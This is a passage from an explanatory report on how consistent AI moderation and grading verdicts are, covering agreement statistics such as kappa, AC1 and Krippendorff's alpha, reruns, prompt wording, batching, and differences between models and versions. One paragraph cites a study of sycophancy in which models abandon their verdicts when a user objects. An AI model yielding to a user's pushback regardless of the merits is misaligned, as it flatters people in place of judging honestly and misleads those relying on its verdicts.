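Kappa and AC1 are nearly the same when the categories are about equally common. In AgreeStat's example, two raters sort 100 subjects into two groups and agree on 75. One rater puts 55 subjects in the first group and the other puts 40 there. Kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

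### The dispute over rare categories

Critics of kappa say it is unfair to raters when one category is rare. Most of the 966 posts that neither run flagged were presumably harmless, and when a model twice declines to flag a harmless post, such as a cake recipe, the agreement is not luck. Yet kappa counts almost all of this agreement as chance. If each run had flagged half of the posts and the runs had still agreed on 98.6%, kappa would have been 0.97.

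In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. They agreed on 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues recommend always using AC1.

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. Two people who guess will agree on a wrong answer about as often as on a right one, so chance agreement is about twice the number of shared mistakes. The researchers subtracted chance agreement from the observed agreement to get what they call true reliability.

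| Split between categories | True reliability | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 99:1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

True reliability barely changed with the split, but kappa fell sharply. Across the whole experiment, percent agreement tracked true reliability best, followed by AC1. Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and a closely related statistic tracked it worst. Zhao and colleagues conclude that kappa assumes raters guess deliberately and as much as possible, whereas real raters guess reluctantly and mainly when the task is hard.

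Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 has a worse fault. Its expected agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two independent raters with the same flagging rate would disagree. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as a category becomes rarer, even though high agreement is then easier to reach. They describe two raters who each put 90% of items in the same category and agree on 80% of all items, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. For these raters, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

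The same thing happens in moderation. The table below compares the running example with three other cases. In all four, a run flags between 26 and 28 of 1,000 posts. Two of the other cases are the collections from the discussion of repeated runs. One has 50 posts that the model flagged half the time, and the other has 5 such posts.

| Case | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
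| 5 posts flagged half the time | 99.5% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% |
| Running example | 98.6% | 0.99 | 0.73 | 26% |
| 50 posts flagged half the time | 97.3% | 0.97 | 0.47 | 52% |
| No flags in common | 94.6% | 0.94 | −0.03 | 100% |

In the last case, AC1 is still 0.94 even though the two runs never flag the same post. A platform that looked only at AC1 could not tell that its flags were unreliable.

The counts that Zec and colleagues publish in their critique imply that the three evaluators labelled nine trials "community" between them, and that two evaluators agreed on only one of the nine. The third never used the label, so a kappa of 0.04 is a fair description of how well the three could identify that kind of trial.

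Zhao and colleagues define true reliability as a share of all items, so the common category dominates their standard as much as it dominates percent agreement. In a two-category task with a 99:1 split, if raters disagreed on 31 of every 100 items, almost all their uses of the rare label would be mistakes. Kappa would be near zero, which is the right result for anyone who has to act on that label.

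Kappa is the better guide for moderation because the rare verdict is the one with consequences. Its critics are still right that a low kappa does not mean most verdicts are unstable, and that kappa depends heavily on the mix of items. A kappa measured on a test set that is half violations is a poor estimate of the same model's kappa on a platform where violations are rare.

### What to report

The table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can calculate every other figure from it. A moderation team could report the running example like this: "Two runs over 1,000 posts flagged 27 each, with 20 in common. Agreement was 98.6%, kappa 0.73 and the reversal rate 26% (95% interval 13% to 45%)." If there are more than two runs or some verdicts are missing, the team should report Krippendorff's alpha instead of kappa. For scores with a cut-off, it should report the absolute-agreement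 form of the intraclass correlation and the share of items that cross the cut-off between runs.

A study can also report AC1 for comparison with studies that use it, but AC1 and kappa are not interchangeable. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their human annotators and an AC1 of 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on posts that Bluesky had moderated. These similar figures do not show that the models agreed about as well as the people did. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the very high AC1 between models on random posts largely to safe content. Vach and Gerke also object to describing AC1 with labels, such as "substantial", that other statisticians devised for kappa.

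### When the raters are reruns of one model

Researchers developed most of these statistics for people who judge the same items separately. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes accuracy from two kinds of consistency. Stability means that one person reaches the same judgments when judging the items again. Replicability means that different people, working independently from the same instructions, reach the same judgments. He ranks stability as the weakest evidence of the three, and reruns of one model can show only stability.

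He also warns that agreement is deceptively high when the raters are close acquaintances or settle their doubts together. Reruns are an extreme case, because they share the same training, the same prompt and every systematic error. Every coefficient would stay the same even if all 20 posts that both runs flagged were harmless, since none of the formulas includes the right answer. A kappa of 0.73 between reruns measures how consistently this configuration repeats its verdicts. Another prompt, another model or a careful moderator might flag quite different posts.

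In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated scores for the appropriateness of 120 written requests. Krippendorff's alpha across five reruns was between 0.91 and 0.94 for every configuration, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models also counted as error. Kishore also built a bias towards longer answers into the simulation. Neither the agreement between reruns nor the close match with simulated human raters revealed this bias, which appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with answer length.

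Some researchers apply statistics from psychological testing to reruns, treating each run like a question in a questionnaire. For M runs, Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's) is

M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the runs' variances / variance of the items' totals)

Each run in the 1,000-post example has a variance of 0.0263, and the number of flags per post (0, 1 or 2) has a variance of 0.0911. Cronbach's alpha is 2 × (1 − 0.0525/0.0911) = 0.85. This is higher than the kappa of 0.73 because alpha describes the total of the two runs, whereas kappa describes a single run.

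Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, prefer a related statistic, McDonald's omega. They had models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times over. If the errors in different runs are uncorrelated, as they assume, omega is

(Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ]

where λᵢ measures how strongly run i reflects the judgment that all the runs share, and θᵢ is the variance of its error. They favour omega because Cronbach's alpha rests on assumptions that may not hold, and the main one is that every λ is equal. For reruns of one configuration that assumption is reasonable, since the runs are interchangeable, so omega adds little. It would matter more if the runs used different prompts or models. A mistake that all 100 runs make becomes part of the shared judgment and raises omega.

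Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also measured agreement between three models, using one run of each, and repeated this 100 times. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, though half the values lay between 0.40 and 0.47. They take this range as a reason to prefer omega, but omega, like Cronbach's alpha, describes the pooled result of all the runs. If a single run has a reliability of 0.3, the pooled result of 100 such runs has a reliability of 0.98, but a platform that acts on one run still gets a verdict with a reliability of 0.3.

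## How wording and presentation change the verdict

Suppose the owner of the gardening forum rewords one of the model's instructions from "Do not sell on the forum" to "Selling on the forum is not allowed". The owner also has the model give its reasons before its verdict instead of after, and sets the software to send 25 posts in each request to save money. The rule is the same, but the model may now remove posts that it would have passed the week before.

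Rewording changes the sentences that state the rule. Rearranging changes the layout of the task: whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation, where the instructions appear, or which other items are in the same request. Retelling changes the account of the conduct, for example when "he kept messaging me" in a complaint becomes "the man kept messaging his colleague".

Rearranging the material a model is given should not change its verdict unless the rule calls for comparing items. Rewording the rule should make no difference if its meaning stays the same, though that is sometimes hard to establish. Retelling what happened should make no difference if the rule is about what someone did and the new version keeps every relevant fact. But if the rule is about how someone spoke, the wording is part of the conduct, so a neutral paraphrase of a sneering comment would deserve a higher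 civility score than the original.

### Reddit dilemmas in altered form

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judge 2,939 posts from early 2025. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged every original post three times at a temperature of 0.4, and the researchers used the most common verdict as their reference.

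Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Two changed what the researchers call the point of view. Six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive remarks 10.8% and a changed point of view 24.3%.

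These rates need a noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when the text and instructions stay the same. Suppose a model flags an item with probability p under one version and q under another. One run of each version gives different verdicts with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2p(1−p) or 2q(1−q), which average p(1−p) + q(1−q). Subtracting this average leaves

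(p − q)²

which is zero only if the change of version makes no difference to how often the model flags the item. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.7, runs of different versions disagree 58% of the time and runs of the same version 42%. The change of version accounts for the other 16 points.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use a looser noise floor, the share of posts on which a model's three baseline runs did not all agree. It ranged from 4% to 13%, so they describe the effect of surface edits as largely noise. But three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When one run differs from the other two, only two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs would disagree on about two thirds as many posts.

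| Model | Three runs not all the same | Two runs differ (estimate) | Surface edits | Changed point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Surface edits changed nearly three times as many of GPT-4.1's verdicts as a plain rerun would, but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek V3's. Where the edits did have an effect, it was less than five percentage points. Some of the changed verdicts may have been justified. For example, one edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image, details that a careful reader might consider relevant. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that the core conflict survived in all of them, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in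 8.

The point-of-view result is far above the noise floor, but the narrator's voice explains only part of it. The original posts were already in the first person, and the "first-person" version kept that voice but removed references to Reddit and its slang. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This version still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The researchers had also changed the instructions. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and offered its slang labels, but the prompt for the rewrites left out the forum's name and used plain labels about fault. The six-point gap between the first-person and third-person versions is therefore a better guide to the effect of voice than the 24.3%.

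Some of those changes are reasonable because the persuasive remark adds information. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", for example, is evidence about the narrator's conduct. Other remarks add only an opinion. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her severely anxious, and three of the four models blamed no one. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, although the events were the same. Across all the posts, this sort of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

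Verdicts that blamed no one flipped most often, in 54.0% of cases, followed by those that blamed everyone (50.6%), the narrator (29.8%) and the other party (8.9%). The order is more trustworthy than the percentages, which conflict with other figures in the paper. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the baseline, and the overall flip rate was 12.4%, so the remaining verdicts can have flipped only about 17% of the time on average, which is lower than all three rates reported for them. Another passage gives the rate for verdicts that blamed no one as 30.2%.

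No-fault verdicts are understandably fragile, because the model has to find both people blameless and a small doubt about either is enough to change the result. They are also fairly rare, so, as with rare flags, a modest number of changes affects a large share of them.

Rerunning the model on unaltered posts can identify many of the posts whose verdicts flip when the post is altered. When the researchers ran 200 original posts 15 times each, verdicts were about twice as likely to flip under an alteration for posts with mixed results as for posts with nearly uniform results.

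### The same dilemmas under rearranged instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rearranged the task for 1,200 texts, 100 from each of the twelve versions. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed the order, and another moved the instructions into the system message, which developers use for standing instructions. On unaltered posts, reversing the order changed 22.8% of verdicts and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Their main figure for agreement among these structured arrangements is 67.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.55. Their results for individual models are somewhat higher, with pairs of arrangements agreeing on an average of 71% to 78% of verdicts.

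An explanation can influence the verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict. Models blamed everyone or no one in 20.5% of cases when they wrote the explanation first, compared with 15.2% when they gave the verdict first.

Ordinary posts would probably show less change, because the researchers balanced the sample so that each of the four main verdicts made up a quarter of it, which gave the fragile verdicts far more weight than in the full collection. Plain reruns would also change more verdicts in this sample than in the full collection. In the printed prompts, the system message used shorter definitions of the labels, so the test of moving the instructions there did not isolate the effect of their position. Under that arrangement GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11%, so a layout that changes few of one model's verdicts can change many of another's.

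The final arrangement gave the models the dilemma without instructions. This changed 55% of verdicts, but it also changed the task. The models often gave advice without blaming anyone, and another model had to infer a verdict from it. In a check on 59 responses, that model agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with the other only 56%.

Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured arrangements for 67.8% of texts, and for 69.2% with extended thinking. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than their reasoning. Reasoning models tended to recheck their conclusions on the texts where verdicts were least stable, so rechecking seems to indicate that a case is hard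 more than it helps resolve it.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

### Adding detail to a written policy

Majumdar and colleagues found much steadier verdicts with newer models. Their collection, ModerationBench, contains four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: a random sample (2.7% unsafe), posts that Bluesky had moderated (83.7%), unmoderated posts that closely resembled the moderated ones (34.6%) and posts from verified organisations (none).

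The researchers gave models the policy at four levels of detail, from bare label definitions to the full text. On the random sample, Gemma 4 made the same decision to flag or pass a post at every level for 95% of posts, and Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%.

The choice of items explains much of the contrast with the Reddit study. People usually write to "Am I the Asshole?" about a dispute, whereas most Bluesky posts would give a moderator no reason to hesitate. The harmless posts keep the percentage of unchanged decisions high, as they do for percent agreement. With the full policy, Gemma flagged about 43 of the 1,000 random posts and Qwen about 38. Gemma's decision changed at some level on roughly 50 posts and Qwen's on roughly 40, so each model changed its decision on about as many posts as it flagged.

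The measured flip rate also depends on the number of categories. The Reddit study counted any change among five verdicts as a flip, but 42% of the flips under altered text did not change whether the narrator was to blame. Counting only changes in blame would lower the overall flip rate from 12.4% to about 7%. When Majumdar and colleagues looked at specific labels on posts that Bluesky had moderated, they found that the labels changed more often, mostly to related ones. "Rude" and "sexual" changed most.

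A written policy probably also helps, because it gives the model definitions to apply, while the Reddit prompt relies on a general notion of blame. The two studies cannot show how much it helps, because they also used different models and temperatures and tested different kinds of change.

Models can also change their verdicts on clear items. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how eleven frontier models responded when a user challenged their verdicts. The effect was several times larger near a model's decision boundary, but items the model was certain about accounted for about half of the total effect where the effect was greatest. A user's objection pushes a model harder than a reworded prompt does, but the result is a reason not to test only borderline items.

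### Other items in the same request

Sending many items in one request saves repeating the instructions, and Anthropic recommends it for moderation that does not need to happen in real time. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether the verdict on an item depends on the other items in the request. It used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating harm in social media comments, marking short student answers and inferring star ratings from reviews. Five small open models judged every item alone and in three random arrangements of 25 items per request. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not affect the verdicts.

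For comparison, the researchers kept the batches the same and made trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction or changing the items' labels. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Decisions changed by new batches | Largest effect of a trivial change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Student answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

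Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on comments and student answers. They changed few decisions on star ratings, which were the easy task. On the two harder tasks, high confidence only partly prevented changes. Items that a model judged with high confidence on their own still flipped 6% to 21% of the time between batches.

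When a model judges the twelfth comment in a batch of 25, it has already read the other 24 comments and written eleven verdicts. Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of the comments and the verdicts by editing the model's unfinished answers. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the text of the other comments changed 9% to 26%. The order of the other comments mattered more than which comments they were.

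An accuracy check would miss most of the effects of wording and presentation. A small version of Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, yet its ranking of comments by harm matched human labels slightly better in batches.

A little geometry explains why such small shifts in scores change so many decisions. Suppose the model gives each item a hidden score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the model flags items above a cut-off. Let ρ be the correlation between an item's scores in two different batches. If the cut-off is at the median, the share of decisions that differ is

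arccos(ρ) / π

If batches account for 1% of the variance in scores, ρ is 0.99 and 4.5% of decisions differ between batches; if they account for 10%, 14.4% differ. In the 1% case, a cut-off that flags only 2.7% of items reduces the share of all decisions that differ from 4.5% to about 0.7%, but about 13% of the flagged items would still lose their flag in another batch.

Smaller batches help little. With five items per request, 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from those on single items. Judging the same batch in nine orders and taking the majority verdict removed less than half of the flips between batches. Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per request for ambiguous material. The platform can avoid most of the extra cost by caching the instructions, so that the server does not reprocess them for each request.

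### Reversed research findings

Researchers often have a model label thousands of texts and then test whether two groups differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and several paraphrases of the prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

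In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, someone searching for a convenient result could find at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. Even a researcher who picked a reasonable combination without looking at the results would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested, most often by missing a real difference.

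Relatively few wrong labels can reverse a comparison between two groups if the errors fall mainly on one of them. Suppose a researcher compares rudeness on two forums, and the members of one often swear at their computers, not at each other. A prompt that leads the model to treat all swearing as rude could make that forum look ruder than the other, even if most labels stayed the same.

Baumann and colleagues attribute less than 1% of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion to prompt design. This means that no style of prompt reliably protected against wrong conclusions, though a particular paraphrase could still change a particular result. The figure is not the prompt's share of the variance in verdicts.

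### When a changed prompt is a changed rule

Someone could object that these changes are not noise, because the prompt contains the rule and a judge given a different rule should reach different verdicts.

For ModerationBench, the objection is largely right. Bluesky's short definition of "rude" covers crude language without constructive purpose. The detailed version that Majumdar and colleagues compiled exempts crude language aimed at a situation instead of a person. Someone who swears about a cancelled train breaks the short rule but not the detailed one, so the verdict should change. The researchers call some of the changes "expected and even desirable".

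The objection may also explain part of the point-of-view result on Reddit. Being at fault is not quite the same as being an asshole, since people can be within their rights and still behave badly. But the objection cannot explain the effect of batches, because no sensible reading of a rule about harm makes a comment more harmful when a stranger's comment is in the same request.

Two prompts can be treated as stating different rules if someone who understands the rule can describe an item that is a violation under one prompt but not the other. If nobody can, they are prompt variants, and any flips beyond the noise floor are measurement error. The search for such an item has to come before anyone sees the model's verdicts, because afterwards it is easy to invent a difference in meaning that fits the flips.

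"Do not sell on the forum" and "Selling on the forum is not allowed" pass this test. "No commercial activity" fails it, because a neighbour who asks for money towards compost may be selling seedlings without running a business. If the forum's owner switches to that wording, a change in the verdict on the seedlings post would not be evidence that the model is unreliable.

Verdicts can shift consistently in one direction even when the rule stays the same. IBM's Granite 3.3, one of the small models that Xie and Alanwar tested, flagged 59% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 43% when it judged them in batches. The harm scale was the same both times, so the shift came from the arrangement of the request.

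Vague rules are harder to deal with. If the forum's rule doesn't settle whether a contribution towards compost turns a gift into a sale, people will disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing for the seedlings post. The owner can resolve this by writing the answer into the rule. Until then, a phrase the owner chose for its style may decide whether the member's post stays up.

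## How the choice of model and version changes the verdict

Suppose the newspaper can choose between three models to rate the civility of comments from 1 to 7. It tries each model on the same four comments and, as before, hides any comment rated below 3.

| Comment | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 6 | 7 | 6 |

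Model X hides the first two comments and Model Y hides only the first. Y rates every comment one point higher than X, so the two differ only in severity, a judge's general tendency to be strict or lenient. If the newspaper raises the cut-off for Y from 3 to 4, Y hides the same two comments as X.

Model Z hides the second and third comments. Its average rating is 3.25, the same as X's, so it is no stricter overall. X and Z differ in which comments they rate as uncivil, which is an item-by-model interaction. Moving Z's cut-off would not make its verdicts match X's, because Z rates the third comment lowest. Any cut-off that hides the first comment also hides the third, which X leaves up.

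The newspaper's daily count of hidden comments would show the difference between X and Y, but not the difference between X and Z, because each of those hides two. To choose between X and Z, someone has to read the comments and decide which model is right.

### Seven moderation systems and 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million sentences. Two were moderation endpoints, services from OpenAI and Mistral that only classify content. Four were general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Perspective.

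The researchers built the sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hateful phrase, and most also call for exclusion or harm. Each group has the same 7,668 hateful sentences, with only the group's name changed. Nearly 380,000 neutral and positive sentences test for false alarms.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint, 0.80 for Mistral Large, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Perspective. These averages alone do not show which system is stricter, because a verdict also depends on the score at which a system flags text. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's endpoint flags text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag text that both scored at 0.5. They also take the wide spread of scores from OpenAI's endpoint as a sign of inconsistent decisions, but the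 sentences range from insults to explicit calls for harm, so a system that separated them well would also produce a wide spread.

The systems diverged most on groups defined by education, special interests or class, and least on those defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. It was lowest, at 0.09 to 0.12, for three slurs. This may be partly because every system scores the most offensive sentences close to 1, which leaves little room for disagreement.

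Average scores for two of the groups show an interaction clearly.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's endpoint gives the lowest score in the first column and the second-highest in the second column. No single adjustment would align its scores with the others on both groups. A rule that protects religion but not political opinion would produce this pattern, though the study did not test that explanation.

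Positive sentences produced even larger gaps. Claude scored sentences that praised Black people but referred to them by a slur at 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them at 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. A moderator could defend either treatment of the slurs, depending on whether the rule bans slurs themselves or attacks on people. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so some of the disagreement is over what counts as hate speech. A platform that supplies a written policy should see less disagreement. For example, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed when both had Bluesky's full policy.

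The general-purpose models returned a yes-or-no verdict as well as a score, and the two did not always match. For some slurs, Claude and GPT-4o answered yes at almost any score, but for other groups they did so only at higher scores. A platform that applied one cut-off to the scores would therefore get some verdicts that differ from the model's own.

The study has no human ratings, so it shows that the systems disagree but not which of them is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the results with human perceptions. Template sentences also lack the context that moderators use, and the general-purpose models date from 2024.

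### Nine models on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compares models' ratings with human ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol put the same questions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

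They analysed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the hatefulness of a comment from the habits of the rater. Each question has a series of possible answers, which the researchers number so that a higher number always means more hateful. The model describes how likely a rater is to choose answer k instead of the next lower answer, k−1:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

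The left side is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The right side has four terms:

- θₙ is the hatefulness of comment n.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of question i. Fewer comments call for genocide than show disrespect, so the genocide question has a higher difficulty.
- αⱼ is the severity of rater j, who may be a person or a language model.
- τₖ is the threshold for answer k, such as the extra step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

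Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.0, the question has a difficulty of 0.4, and the answer has a threshold of 0.2. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.4 and the odds of the higher answer are e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the right side is 0.9 and the odds are about 2.5 to 1.

Sachdeva and Boudol call a rater "severe" if it gives low scores, as a severe examiner does. On this scale a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. A moderation team would probably call that rater lenient.

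All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Their severity scores, where lower means readier to flag, ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. That gap of 1.09 means Llama's odds of giving the higher answer to the same question about the same comment are about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52). Models from the same provider could differ greatly.

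### Where severity depends on the question or the group

The basic Rasch equation has no interaction term, so it assumes that a strict rater is equally strict on every comment and every question. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this assumption by adding terms for combinations of model and question, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant.

Every model labelled comments as hate speech more readily than expected from its overall severity, but the models generally flagged dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than expected. For example, about 65% of people but only 22% of the models rated a comment that used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most serious questions literally, yet apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language near a targeted group. A platform could therefore find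 the same model too strict or too lenient depending on which question it asked.

Most models also flagged less readily when the researchers put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last. The shift was significant only for the four models with the lowest capability scores (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5), whose odds of a higher answer fell by 24% to 46%. Severity therefore depends on the whole configuration, including the layout of the prompt, and not on the model alone.

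In the last test, the researchers used 5,990 comments and 14 target groups, and found significant effects in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity and the human ratings predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. These are mostly differences between models and people, but the models also differed from one another on comments about Black people. The more capable models generally flagged those comments less readily than predicted, and the less capable ones more readily. Significant effects were common, but some may be small, because even a small effect can reach significance with thousands of comments.

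A scale built only from the models' answers nonetheless ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, the models also agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. This agreement does not make them better raters, since all nine models tended to flag comments more readily than the median person.

Sachdeva and Boudol took only one answer per comment from each configuration, mostly at a temperature of 1. They argue that repeated runs would hardly change the standard errors because the sample of comments is so large. This is reasonable for the group analysis, but less so for the severity and question-order results, which come from just 70 comments. The study also cannot show how often a second run would change the verdict on a particular comment.

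### New versions in essay grading

Replacing a model with its successor can change severity and create interactions, just as switching to a competitor's model can. Much of the controlled evidence comes from other tasks, such as grading essays or comparing chatbot answers. It shows how verdicts can change between versions, but the changes may be larger or smaller when models judge conduct.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. In a preregistered analysis, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human graders' average to 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone who chose a model by its correlation would not see the 219-point gap in severity between the most lenient model and the harshest.

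The twelve models included five pairs of older and newer versions. In the table, a positive shift means the newer version judged more generously, and kappa is quadratic-weighted.

| Change of version | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
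| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in different directions, even within one family of models: Sonnet became more generous and then much stricter. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have seemed 133 points worse.

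Sunkavalli then calibrated each model by estimating its average offset from human scores on 100 essays and subtracting it. This almost completely removed the false 133-point decline. But the typical error on individual essays fell only from 191 points to 160, because models and graders still disagreed about which essays were better. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Afterwards it still misjudged about a quarter of them, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%.

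### Changes in ranking and loss of detail

A commercial provider can change its servers at the same time as its model, which makes the effect of the model change hard to isolate. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this by using open models whose files they could keep unchanged. Their preregistered study compared an older and a newer version of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small as graders of machine-learning research proposals, which is again a different task from judging conduct.

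Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mainly a change in severity, since it was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

The average score barely changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. A wider spread of scores could produce this pattern without changing the order of the proposals, but it doesn't fully explain the shift, because a straight-line conversion from old scores to new accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

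Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read only the reasons would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version graded code without this problem, so a version that fails at one task may work well at another.

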